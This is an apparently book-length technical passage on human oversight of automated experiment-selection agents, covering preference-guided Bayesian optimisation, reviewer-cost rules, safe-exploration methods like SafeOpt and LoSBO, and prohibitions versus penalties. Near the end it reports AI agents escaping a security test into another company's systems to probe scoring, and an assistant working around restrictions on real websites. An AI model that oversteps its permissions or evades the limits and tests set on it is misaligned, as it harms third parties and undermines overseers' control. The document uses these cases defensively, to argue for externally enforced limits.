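### Changing the goal or the settings

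An overseer can redirect an agent that maximises expected information gain (EIG) by changing the target quantity, and the agent then rescores every design. In Bayesian optimisation, the overseer changes the outcome that the surrogate model predicts. Suppose a chemist scores reactions by percentage yield minus w times the grams of waste. Reaction P yields 80% with 30 grams of waste, and reaction Q yields 70% with 10 grams. When w is 0.2, P scores higher, with 74 to Q's 68. If the chemist raises w to 1, Q scores higher, with 60 to P's 50. The software then has to rescore every past experiment and refit its model, which it can do only if the laboratory saved yield and waste separately.

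In *Driving school for self-driving labs*, Snapp and Brown (2023) advise operators to keep adjusting six settings: the goal, the range of designs, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the way the software picks candidates to score, and the data used to fit the model. Their advice comes from a two-year campaign of more than 25,000 experiments on the mechanical properties of 3D-printed structures. The robots kept working while people watched four kinds of plot and changed settings when they saw a reason to.

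| Plot | Warning sign | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome against each setting | The best designs are at the edge of the range | Range of designs |
| Predicted against measured outcome | Almost no correlation | Acquisition function, to explore more |
| Predicted against measured outcome | Predictions level off below the best results | Data used to fit the model |
| Outcome against distance from the newest design | Designs that the model treats as close give very different results | Surrogate model |
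| Two properties plotted together, with the candidates' predicted values | The candidates are sparse | Number of candidates scored |

In Snapp and Brown's campaign, a model fitted to 13,250 results smoothed over the best region and badly underestimated a new design there. Refitting it to the 4,060 results near the best design helped, but 410 results were too few. They warn against discarding results for being unusually high or low, because an exceptional design looks like an outlier. They based this advice on experience and did not test it against a campaign that nobody adjusted.

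### Saying where to look

People often know roughly where good designs are before the campaign starts. They could restrict the search to that region, but the agent would then never find anything outside it. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, instead let people give a probability, π, that each design is the best one. Each score becomes

new score = score × π^(b/n)

where n is the number of the experiment and b expresses how much the person trusts the belief. The change takes one line of code. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1, so the belief fades as data accumulate.

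In the earlier comparison of three enzymes, B had an expected improvement of 1.53 °C and A had 1.08 °C. If a biochemist thinks A is five times as likely as B to be the best, and b is 5, this belief multiplies A's score relative to B's by 5 at the fifth experiment and by 2.2 at the tenth. If the original scores stayed the same, B would overtake A at the 24th experiment.

Hvarfner and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief when the score is expected improvement. The loss here is the expected gap between the best design found and the best possible one, in the worst case. The proven limit on it is the loss of ordinary expected improvement multiplied by

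(largest π / smallest π)^(b/n)

If the largest π is 100 times the smallest and b is 5, this factor falls from 100 at the fifth experiment to 1.6 at the 50th. It approaches 1 only in a long campaign, and people must give every design some chance of being the best.

In simulations on three problems, the researchers gave πBO a narrow belief deliberately centred on the worst region. Within 100 experiments, it recovered to about the level of the standard optimiser. With good beliefs, it stayed ahead throughout, by up to a factor of ten. On an image-classification task, πBO did better after 4 training runs than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. The beliefs in that test came from published default settings, so some of the saving came from the tuning that had produced those defaults.

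πBO does not suit scores based on information, because an informative design need not be one that people expect to perform well. For those agents, people can put their beliefs into the prior, p(θ), as the chemist did by giving carbon deposits a probability of 10%.

### Stating preferences: CoExBO

Few chemists could write down a probability for every mixture of several ingredients, but many could say which of two mixtures looks better. CoExBO, the system by Adachi and colleagues that explains its candidates with Shapley values, learns from such comparisons. It works as follows:

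1. Before the campaign, the person compares randomly chosen pairs of designs, 100 of them in the tests, and says which is more likely to be the best.
2. A second Gaussian process learns to predict these answers. Averaging its predictions over all possible rivals gives each design a preference score, with an uncertainty.
3. The software rescales the preference score to the units of the outcome and combines it with the surrogate model's prediction.
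4. It proposes two designs. One has the highest UCB according to the surrogate model alone, and the other has the highest UCB according to the combination.
5. The person sees maps of both models and the Shapley values, and picks one design to run.
6. After the result, the software estimates the probability that the person picked the better design. It also adds the choice to the preference data.

The combined prediction in step 3 is a weighted average:

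combined prediction = w × prediction from preferences + (1 − w) × prediction from experiments

w = 1 / (1 + V/σ² + γt²)

Here V is the variance of the rescaled preference score, σ is the surrogate model's standard deviation, t is the round, and γ sets how fast the person's influence fades. The combined standard deviation is σ√(1 − w). If the two models are equally certain and γ is 0.01, the value used in the tests, the preferences have a weight of 50% at the start, 33% at round 10, 17% at round 20 and 6% at round 40. Inconsistent answers raise V, which reduces the weight from the start, a protection that πBO lacks.

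With √β at 1, the surrogate model alone gives enzyme B a UCB of 64 and enzyme A 62, so it proposes B. Suppose the biochemist's comparisons imply 52 °C for B and 62 °C for A, and that the two models are equally certain about each enzyme. At the start, the combination gives B a UCB of 59.2 and A 62.2, so it proposes A, and the biochemist can choose between the two enzymes. By round 40, if nothing else had changed, the combination would give B 63.5 and A 62.0, so both proposals would be B.

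This fading is the basis of what Adachi and colleagues call a no-harm guarantee. Over more rounds, the second candidate converges on the first, so even someone who always picks the worse one ends up with ordinary UCB. "Harm" here means a slower search, not physical danger.

The guarantee assumes that the true outcome of every design lies within the surrogate model's stated range, which an overconfident model would violate. It also provides little information about early rounds. For those, the paper gives a limit on the ratio between the losses with and without preferences, but the proof divides one upper limit by another, so it compares the two guarantees rather than the actual losses. The protection also weakens oversight because it works by reducing the person's influence, so an overseer who notices a serious problem at round 40 needs a different control.

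Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with four battery researchers, who looked for the most conductive electrolyte, the liquid that carries ions through a battery. They could vary the amount of lithium salt and two solvent ratios. The experiments were simulated, with outcomes taken from curves fitted to published measurements and noise added. One task used a well-known combination of solvents, and the other used a combination unfamiliar to all four researchers.

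On both tasks, CoExBO found good mixtures faster than the eight methods it was compared with, including manual search, ordinary UCB and πBO. It was faster than ordinary UCB even without explanations, but explanations made the researchers' choices more accurate and sped up the search further. They helped most in later rounds, when the two candidates were similar and choices made without explanations became erratic. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only four participants.

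In simulations with an artificial chooser, CoExBO beat the alternatives on four of five test functions. The fifth function had a single peak, so there were no false peaks for the chooser to rule out. When the chooser gave deliberately wrong answers, CoExBO did about as well as ordinary UCB.

### Feedback that arrives late

CoExBO waits for an answer every round. A laboratory that runs all night needs a way to use opinions whenever they arrive. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, split the work into two processes. One keeps choosing and running experiments. The other shows pairs of past designs to an expert and updates a preference model, r, whenever answers come in. The model assumes that

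probability of preferring design 1 to design 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

so a difference of 1 in r corresponds to a 73% preference. The first process reads the latest version and scores designs by

score = f + γr

where f is an outcome drawn at random from the surrogate model's predictions, r is drawn in the same way from the preference model, and γ is the weight on the expert.

Each round of the simulations had a 10% chance of receiving three answers. That was enough to clearly improve the search on all four mathematical test functions when the surrogate was a Gaussian process. With a neural network, feedback worsened the results on one function. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to keeping γ fixed at 1, and suggest reducing it as data accumulate.

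These conditions are favourable because the simulated expert always preferred the design closer to the true optimum. In more realistic tests on three drug-discovery datasets, the answers came from a model trained on the preferences of 35 chemists, and occasional feedback still helped.

In another test, the simulated expert preferred designs far from the optimum, as a chemist might prefer molecules that are easy to make. The search moved towards those designs, and moved further when the expert answered more often. The expert could steer the agent, but the agent would have followed a mistaken expert just as readily. Asking about pairs chosen by BALD worked worse than asking about pairs chosen at random.

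### Choosing from a short list

Another approach lets people make the final choice without changing the scores. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) have the software find the design with the highest score and then add a few alternatives, usually three. It chooses alternatives by balancing their total score against how much they differ from each other and from the top design. It measures difference by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the designs. For two designs with similarity k, this is 1 − k², which is 0 for identical designs and 1 for unrelated ones. The expert then picks one design from the list to run.

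Savage and del Rio Chanona first simulated experts of varying skill. On two-dimensional problems without noise, the expert had to pick the best option 75% of the time to beat the standard algorithm. When the noise was 10% of the range of outcomes, even picking at random from the list beat it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from trying more varied designs, so a laboratory that wants to know what its experts contribute should compare their choices with random ones. Longer lists helped skilled experts but made bad ones do slightly worse.

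Six chemical engineering postgraduates then worked on two simulated problems. One was the shape and operation of a coiled-tube reactor, and the other was the light and nitrogen supply for a culture of cyanobacteria. On average they did better than the standard algorithm on both, but their lead on the reactor shrank over the 32 rounds. They could also propose up to eight starting designs, and much of their advantage on the culture problem came from these. Simple patterns, such as constant light, were better starting points than random ones.

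The participants' comments revealed a weakness of the method. The surrogate model learns only from experiments that are run, so a rejected design keeps its high score and the software recommends it again. One participant wanted to reject every option, and another asked not to see a certain design again. A third knowingly picked a poor design, using up an experiment, to stop the software from recommending it.

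### Vetoes that the agent can learn from

A simple veto removes one experiment from the candidates before the software picks the one with the highest score. But if a chemist rejects a reaction at 80 °C, the software may next propose the same reaction at 79 °C. A useful veto therefore needs to cover a range of conditions. Preferably, it also includes a reason and an expiry date, so that a mistaken veto does not rule out those conditions forever.

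Software can also work out the range from examples. *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties* (Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues, 2022) simulated a search for a perovskite (a type of crystal used in solar cells) that would survive heat, humidity and light. The agent varied the proportions of three ingredients and measured how much a thin film of the material changed colour. One region of possible mixtures contained stable, good-quality materials. Another seemed almost as stable, but many of its films were badly formed, so their measurements meant little.

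The researchers had rated photographs of real films from 0 for good to 3 for poor. A model fitted to those ratings played the part of the human expert. As ratings came in, a second Gaussian process predicted the rating, r, of untested mixtures on a rescaled range from −1 to 1, and the software multiplied each score by

1 / (1 + e^(r/s))

where s sets how sharply poor quality counts. A mixture with r at −2s keeps 88% of its score, and one with r at 2s keeps 12%. This discourages poor designs without excluding them.

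The software prompted people for a rating only if nobody had rated a similar mixture and the predicted stability was changing quickly nearby, and it did not wait for the answer. Over 25 repeats, the agent with human ratings was closer to the right region after 15 rounds than the agent without them was after 100, although people saw only about 5% of the samples. Rating every sample helped only slightly more.

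Without the ratings, people could not have detected the problem from the agent's results, because both versions found materials with about the same measured stability. Tiihonen and colleagues also note that the surrogate model is less reliable in the regions that people steered the agent away from. They recommend returning to those regions once someone finds a better way to prepare the samples.

### When guidance makes the search worse

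Fading lets the agent recover from a mistaken belief over time, but a laboratory may run too few rounds for that to happen. SAMPLE's agents ran for 20 rounds, and a πBO belief can still determine the choice at round 20, as it did for enzyme A. People should therefore set b lower for short campaigns, unless they have good evidence for the belief.

Even experts whose beliefs are right can search inefficiently. Savage and del Rio Chanona describe Kanarik and colleagues' study of semiconductor manufacturing, in which experts sped up the early search, but their habit of changing only one or two settings at a time may have hindered the later search. This suggests giving experts the most influence at the start, as πBO and CoExBO do.

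Another risk is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first option or estimate one sees. One battery researcher at first relied heavily on the algorithm's suggestions, while another kept trusting personal preferences even as the surrogate model improved. CoExBO tries to correct both tendencies by reporting the probability that each choice was right. But the surrogate model produces this probability, so when the model is wrong, the feedback would push people towards its mistakes. Recording the expert's opinion before showing the agent's ranking would at least keep that opinion independent of the ranking.

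Reviewers may also start approving everything. If 95% of proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 95% of the time, so a high rate of correct approvals is weak evidence of careful review. The overseer can measure attention by adding proposals with known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. These proposals never reach the robots, even if the reviewer approves them.

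Careful reviewers may still disagree. For *TASTE*, the study behind the benchmark of AI safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements the researcher was highly confident in, but no better than chance for the rest.

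The 77% agreement on the final benchmark comes from favourable cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. It also doesn't show that the judgements were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, is too little for a considered opinion, but few laboratories could spend even that long judging each experiment.

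Models made more systematic errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 69% of pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, compared with 60% of all pairs. A laboratory that uses a model to screen proposals should show the model each pair in both orders and send the pair to a person if the model's answer changes.

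Spotting an unsound method may be easier than predicting which idea a researcher will prefer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to spot unsound methods separately, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and the soundness scores that reviewers gave the original papers.

### When asking is worth the time

If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours. Two people working eight-hour days without a break could not keep up.

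The agent therefore has to choose what to ask about, and it can treat the reviewer's answer as one more source of data with a cost. Let p be the probability that a proposal has a fault, and L the loss from running a faulty one. The reviewer catches a fault with probability q and wrongly rejects a sound proposal with probability f, which loses G. Asking costs c, including any delay. The expected losses are

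without asking: pL

with asking: p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)fG + c

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the agent should ask when

pqL − (1 − p)fG > c

The left side is the expected loss avoided. Suppose a faulty run wastes $200, dropping a sound proposal loses $20, and the reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals. Five minutes of review at $100 an hour costs $8.33. The agent should then ask the reviewer whenever the probability of a fault is above 5.8%.

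If 40 of the day's 200 proposals have a 15% chance of a fault and the other 160 have a 1% chance, the agent should ask about only the 40. Reviewing them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and saves the laboratory about $593 after paying the reviewer. Reviewing all 200 would cost about $643 more than reviewing none, because so few of the other 160 have faults.

The rule also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who rejected half of all proposals at random would avoid an expected loss of only $6.50 on each of the 40 riskier proposals, which is less than the cost of asking. The overseer can estimate q from the proposals with known faults, and f by having a second person recheck a sample of rejections. Approval should be mandatory when the harm could be serious or irreversible, regardless of the rule's result.

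The weak point is that the agent estimates p itself. If it is overconfident and puts the risk for the 40 proposals at 3%, it calculates an avoided loss of $3.83 each and asks about none of them. The laboratory loses the $593 saving, and the reviewer gets no sign that anything is wrong. If the agent instead puts the risk for the other 160 at 10%, it asks about all 200, and the reviewer has 17 hours of work and a strong temptation to approve proposals without reading them. The agent also assigns no probability to a type of fault it has never considered. In the perovskite search, the badly formed films looked like successes, so a rule based on the agent's estimate of failure could easily have missed them.

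A reviewer can check p by also reading a random sample of the proposals that the agent did not ask about, grouped by the risk it stated. Reading ten a day from the group marked 3% would take 50 minutes a day. Over five days, the reviewer would expect to catch about one fault if the 3% were right. Catching six in the 50 proposals would instead give an estimate of 15%, after correcting for the 20% of faults that the reviewer misses. If the agent used that estimate instead of its own, it would start asking about those proposals.

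## Staying within physical safety limits while learning them

A reviewer can veto a dangerous experiment only after recognising the danger. With a new reaction, perhaps nobody yet knows which temperatures would raise the pressure beyond what the reactor can hold. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that known limits are easy to respect, because software can check each proposal before it runs. It is harder to respect a limit on a measurable quantity, such as pressure or toxicity, when the agent can learn which designs stay within the limit only by running experiments that might exceed it.

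### Growing a set of safe designs

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which runs only designs in its safe set, the designs that its model currently certifies as meeting the limit. People supply at least one starting design that they know is safe, the lowest acceptable value h, and L, the fastest that the measured quantity can change between designs. The software then repeats these steps:

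1. A Gaussian process gives every design a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, which are μ − √β σ and μ + √β σ. The software keeps the tightest bounds so far, so the intervals never widen.
2. The safe set grows. A new design d′ joins if some design d already in the set satisfies ℓ(d) − L × distance(d, d′) ≥ h.
3. The software marks two groups inside the set. One contains designs that could still be the best. The other contains designs that could enlarge the set if their results turned out well.
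4. It runs the design with the widest interval in either group and updates the model.

For an upper limit, such as one on pressure, the software can use the margin (the limit minus the pressure) and set h to zero. Suppose a reactor can hold 10 bar, and at 80 °C the lower bound on the margin is 2 bar. If the pressure can change by at most 0.5 bar per degree, the margin stays at or above zero for at least 2 / 0.5 = 4 degrees, so the safe set grows to include temperatures up to 84 °C.

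If the pressure actually rises by only 0.2 bar per degree, an exact measurement at 84 °C shows a margin of 1.2 bar, which certifies another 2.4 degrees as safe, up to 86.4 °C. The next steps reach 87.8 and 88.7 °C, and the safe set approaches the true limit at 90 °C. If the measurements leave the lower bound 0.2 bar below the true margin, the set stops growing at 89 °C.

Step 3 includes the second group because the edge of the safe set is often a poor place to look for good results. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that picks the design with the highest UCB within the safe set. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it ignored unpromising designs at the edge and so never expanded the set past them. In another test, they used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where the response had to stay above a threshold. Ordinary UCB soon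 violated the threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe region and violated it very rarely.

SafeOpt's guarantee requires that the starting designs are safe, that L is correct, that the noise averages zero and stays within a known size, and that the true function's norm is below a known number. The norm, which is defined by the Gaussian process, measures how large and how wiggly a function is. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise, every experiment in the campaign is safe, and after enough rounds the software identifies a design within ε of the best one it can safely reach.

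SafeOpt originally applied its safety limit to the same quantity it was maximising. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to handle several limits on other quantities, so a chemist can maximise yield while keeping pressure and temperature within bounds.

### Accepting more risk

Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, cared more about learning an accurate model than finding the best design. In their method, one Gaussian process classifies designs as safe or unsafe, and the agent chooses the design with the highest entropy among those that are safe enough, which for a Gaussian process is the one with the largest σ. They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on keeping a pendulum upright.

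An overseer should ask whether such a probability applies to each experiment or to all of them together. If each of 60 independent experiments has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Limiting each experiment's risk to 0.083% is enough to keep the total risk below 5%, but this requires a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations instead of 1.6.

Constrained Bayesian optimisation cares about limits mainly in the final answer. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) gives its most common score as

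score = expected improvement × probability of meeting every limit

Suppose an agent scores each run by multiplying its expected improvement by its chance of staying below a 10 bar limit. A run at 95 °C with an expected improvement of 6 yield points and a 40% chance scores 2.4. A run at 84 °C with an expected improvement of 1.5 points and a 99% chance scores 1.5. The agent chooses the 95 °C run, even though that run will probably exceed the limit. SAMPLE's activity term worked in a similar way, but an inactive enzyme is not a safety hazard.

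This score does not guarantee that the experiments run along the way stay within the limits. Even the final design may not, because, as *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) notes, noisy measurements can never confirm that a design meets its limits. One remedy is to accept only designs that, according to the model, have a high probability of meeting them, say 95%, but early in a campaign there may be no such designs.

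Other methods allow a limited rate of violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) keeps the rate of unsafe experiments within a chosen limit without assuming anything about how the measured quantity behaves, but that limit cannot be zero. A 5% limit would allow three violations in 60 experiments, which is tolerable if a violation spoils a sample but not if it bursts a reactor.

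### When the bounds are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on β, and the original formula makes it enormous:

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

B comes from the limit on the norm, t is the round, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. With δ at 1%, the interval at round 10 would extend more than 300 standard deviations each way even if γ were only 1. No safe set could grow with an interval that wide. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee.

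They then tested this on 100 functions with a norm of 10, doing 10,000 runs of 20 experiments on each. Some versions used a newer formula, in which the number of standard deviations is the assumed norm plus a term for noise. In the table, performance is the quality of the design the software considers best, where 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the best design anywhere.

| Version | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
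|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Assumed norm 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe in all million runs, but nearly a third of them made no progress. The rule of thumb's average failure rate also understates the risk for some functions. A laboratory has only one reaction, and if it resembles the worst function, the rule fails more than a quarter of the time.

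No one has a good way to find the norm, either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that an engineer could use to calculate its value from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that safety depends on this value and that nobody can currently ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

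A correct norm is not enough either if the model's smoothness assumption is wrong. When the Gaussian process was set up for outcomes that vary four times more slowly than they did, safety violations returned in roughly a tenth of runs. Fiedler and colleagues give 12.6% overall and 9.4% for the worst function, which cannot both be right. The overseer can't rely on calibration tests to catch this problem, because random control experiments would have to stay inside the safe set, and the next error is likely to be just outside it.

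LoSBO, their alternative, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. A new design d′ joins the safe set if the latest measurement y, at design d, satisfies

y − E − L × distance(d, d′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If the gauge shows a margin of 2 bar and can be wrong by 0.3 bar, the set grows by 1.7 / 0.5 = 3.4 degrees. Every experiment is then safe, with certainty, provided that L, E and the starting designs are right. The Gaussian process still chooses among the safe designs, so people can change √β to make the search bolder or more cautious without affecting safety. What LoSBO lacks is any proof that it will explore well.

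The perfect safety record in the table is weak evidence, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%. A real laboratory doesn't know those functions, so it has to get L another way. Reactions that release heat speed up as they get hotter, so a slope measured at low temperatures can be far too small. If the pressure rises by 0.8 bar per degree above 80 °C, the supposedly safe run at 84 °C reaches 11.2 bar.

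*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the maximum slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from the data as they arrive and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. *PACSBO* (2024) took a similar approach. Fiedler and colleagues answer that people often know a maximum slope beforehand, whereas estimating anything from data requires experiments that already have to be safe.

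Which side is right seems to depend on the quantity. Physics and the reactor's design can often limit how fast pressure rises over a given range. A small change in a new compound's structure can greatly change its toxicity, and a chemist may be unable to justify a value for either number. A laboratory in that position shouldn't describe its safe set as guaranteed.

King notes that a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard in laboratories run by language-model agents. LoSBO's rule, which has four numbers, is simple enough to build into the instrument controller, which can then refuse any command from the language model that falls outside the safe set.

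### Harm that comes later, and regions out of reach

SafeOpt assumes that experiments don't change the equipment. Suppose each run above 85 °C weakens a seal, lowering the pressure the reactor can hold by 0.1 bar. After 20 such runs, the reactor can hold only 8 bar, but the software still allows 10. Each measurement would look safe until the seal failed.

*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) deals with part of this problem. Schreiter et al. treated each measurement as a separate point, while this method plans a whole sequence of settings and requires it to be safe with at least a chosen probability. The method can account for a reactor that is still hot from the previous step, but not for an effect that nobody measures until weeks later.

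When the harm is measurable but slow to appear, the agent has to wait before enlarging the safe set. If a toxicity test takes three days, the four steps from 80 to 88.7 °C would take 12 days, even if each run lasted only an hour. While it waits, the agent can run experiments inside the current set, which is one reason to choose several starting designs.

SafeOpt can also miss the best design because its safe set grows only through neighbouring designs. Suppose a mixture is stable at low and high concentrations of an additive but foams dangerously in between. Starting from the low end, SafeOpt will never reach the high end, even if the best designs are there. Sui and colleagues show that no method with the same slope limit and measurement error could certify those designs as safe. SafeOpt avoids the dilemma in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem because it doesn't guarantee finding the best design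 overall.

*GoSafe* (2021) lets robots reach safe settings that are separated from the known safe set by unsafe ones. It learns which states a backup controller can rescue the robot from, then tries settings outside the known safe set and switches to the backup if the run starts to go wrong. A chemical laboratory could do the same only if it had a reliable way to stop a reaction midway. Usually, a simpler option is for a chemist to supply a second starting design from published work, but someone has to check that the published conditions match the laboratory's equipment.

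### What laboratories have tried

Most real-world experience with safe methods comes from machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* lists uses on quadrotors, rotating drives, pendulums and legged robots. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) starts from the manufacturer's controller and tunes three settings of a robot arm that had to follow a path without hitting an obstacle. Its method, Colsafe, enlarged the safe set faster than SafeOpt and found better settings sooner. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports finding the best settings for an experimental type of engine in 64.4 seconds.

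These tasks suit the methods well because they have few settings, quick results and a known safe start. Chemistry experiments often have more settings. SafeOpt checks designs on a grid. With 20 values per setting, three settings give 8,000 designs and ten give about 10 trillion. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) warns that the safe set may hardly grow when there are more than ten settings. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid with a variant of LoSBO that searches directly around the designs already tested. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by choosing safe experiments based on how much they should reveal about whether other designs are safe.

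*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* concerns electrical stimulation of the nervous system, where slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. The threshold differs between patients, so a range that is safe for one may not be safe for another. In the paper's simulations, standard optimisers tested the edges of the allowed range too often because their uncertainty was greatest there. This makes a safety violation more likely if people have set the range incorrectly.

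### Bounding the chance of harm across explanations

All these methods rely on a single model of the measured quantity. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes keeping many theories of how the world works, estimating how likely an action is to cause harm under each one, and using the estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

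Suppose the chemist wants to clean the failed catalyst by heating the whole batch in air. If there are carbon deposits, they could burn and overheat the reactor. Earlier tests have left these probabilities:

| Cause of the failure | Current probability | Chance of overheating |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 90% | 0.1% |
| Heat damage | 9% | 2% |
| Carbon deposits | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of overheating is 0.8%, so a laboratory that accepts risks of up to 5% would go ahead. Bengio and colleagues' rule ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With α at 0.004, the carbon theory stays on the list because its probability of 1% is above the 0.4% threshold. The highest risk of overheating under any theory on the list is 50%, which exceeds the laboratory's 5% limit, so the software blocks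 the experiment.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm from any action never exceeds the highest one on the list for that action. The chemist originally gave carbon 10%, so for δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.005. This guarantee holds even though the agent chooses its own experiments, and it doesn't require anyone to know which theory is true. But one of the theories must be true, so the guarantee doesn't cover a cause that nobody listed.

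Another result needs no α and uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, which in this example is also carbon. Once there are enough data, that theory does not underestimate the risk. But the proof requires independent data from an unchanging process, which an agent that adapts its experiments does not produce, and it doesn't show how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With small α, the software rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With large α, explosions were frequent. With intermediate α, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 theories, equally likely at the start, so a 95%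 guarantee would have required α below 0.00005, which is so small that the agent could hardly act. The rule without α was similarly cautious.

The risk limit for each action also has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept. Even software using the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per step, because 25 steps at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

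Several gaps remain before a laboratory could use this. Computing the probabilities of a realistic set of theories and finding the most pessimistic plausible one both take a great deal of computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but then an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate. Evidence about harm also comes only from records. While a gas detector works, "gas escaped" and "the detector recorded gas" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. If the detector fails, the evidence will favour the theory about the record. The proposed protection is to count tampering with the detector as harm and refuse the first attempt.

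Excessive caution may be easier to reduce in a laboratory than in the game, because people can look for evidence against the theory that blocks an action. The chemist can run the earlier burn-and-weigh test on a small sample of the catalyst. If the weight stays the same, the probability of carbon falls to 0.05% and carbon drops off the list. The highest remaining risk is then 2%, so the software allows the cleaning.

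## Permissions, forbidden experiments and approval by people

The rule that first blocked and then allowed the catalyst cleaning relied on an estimate of risk. People want to rule out some experiments regardless of the estimated risk. They cannot rely on a score to do this, because the most dangerous design may also be the most informative.

### Penalties and prohibitions

Suppose the chemist could also look for the cause by reheating the whole failed batch in the reactor. This would provide 0.90 bits, against 0.49 for the impurity test, but it has a 4% chance of starting a fire. The chemist subtracts a penalty from each score:

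score = EIG − λ × probability of a fire

With λ at 15, the agent prefers the impurity test, but small changes can reverse the choice.

| Situation | Reheating the batch | Impurity test | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.49 | Impurity test |
| The chemist widens the target quantity, which makes both experiments more informative | 1.60 − 0.60 = 1.00 | 0.60 | Reheating |
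| The agent puts the risk of fire at 1% | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.49 | Reheating |

For the original question, raising λ to 35 would be enough to stop an agent that knew the risk from reheating the batch, since no experiment can remove more than the chemist's 1.37 bits of uncertainty about the cause. But an agent that put the risk at 1% would subtract only 0.35 bits and would still reheat the batch.

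A prohibition has the same result in all three rows, because the software removes the design before scoring anything. People have to word the prohibition so that software can check it without an estimate from the agent. Software can check "Heat no more than 1 gram of used catalyst in air" this way, but "run nothing dangerous" leaves the agent to decide what counts as dangerous.

Prohibitions reduce the information available from experiments, by 1 bit in the second row. If the software logs this loss and one rule keeps causing large losses, the chemist has a reason to look for a safer version of the prohibited experiment, such as burning and weighing a small sample. Penalties are still suitable for the use of resources that people are willing to trade for information, such as reagents and instrument time.

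Many language-model agents don't compute a score that a penalty could be subtracted from, and telling them the limits may not be enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test and into another company's systems. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn about the test's scoring. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Neither report concerns a laboratory, but both are good reasons to enforce limits with software the agent doesn't control.

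### How a permission system works

In a permission system, the agent proposes an action and separate software decides whether it may run:

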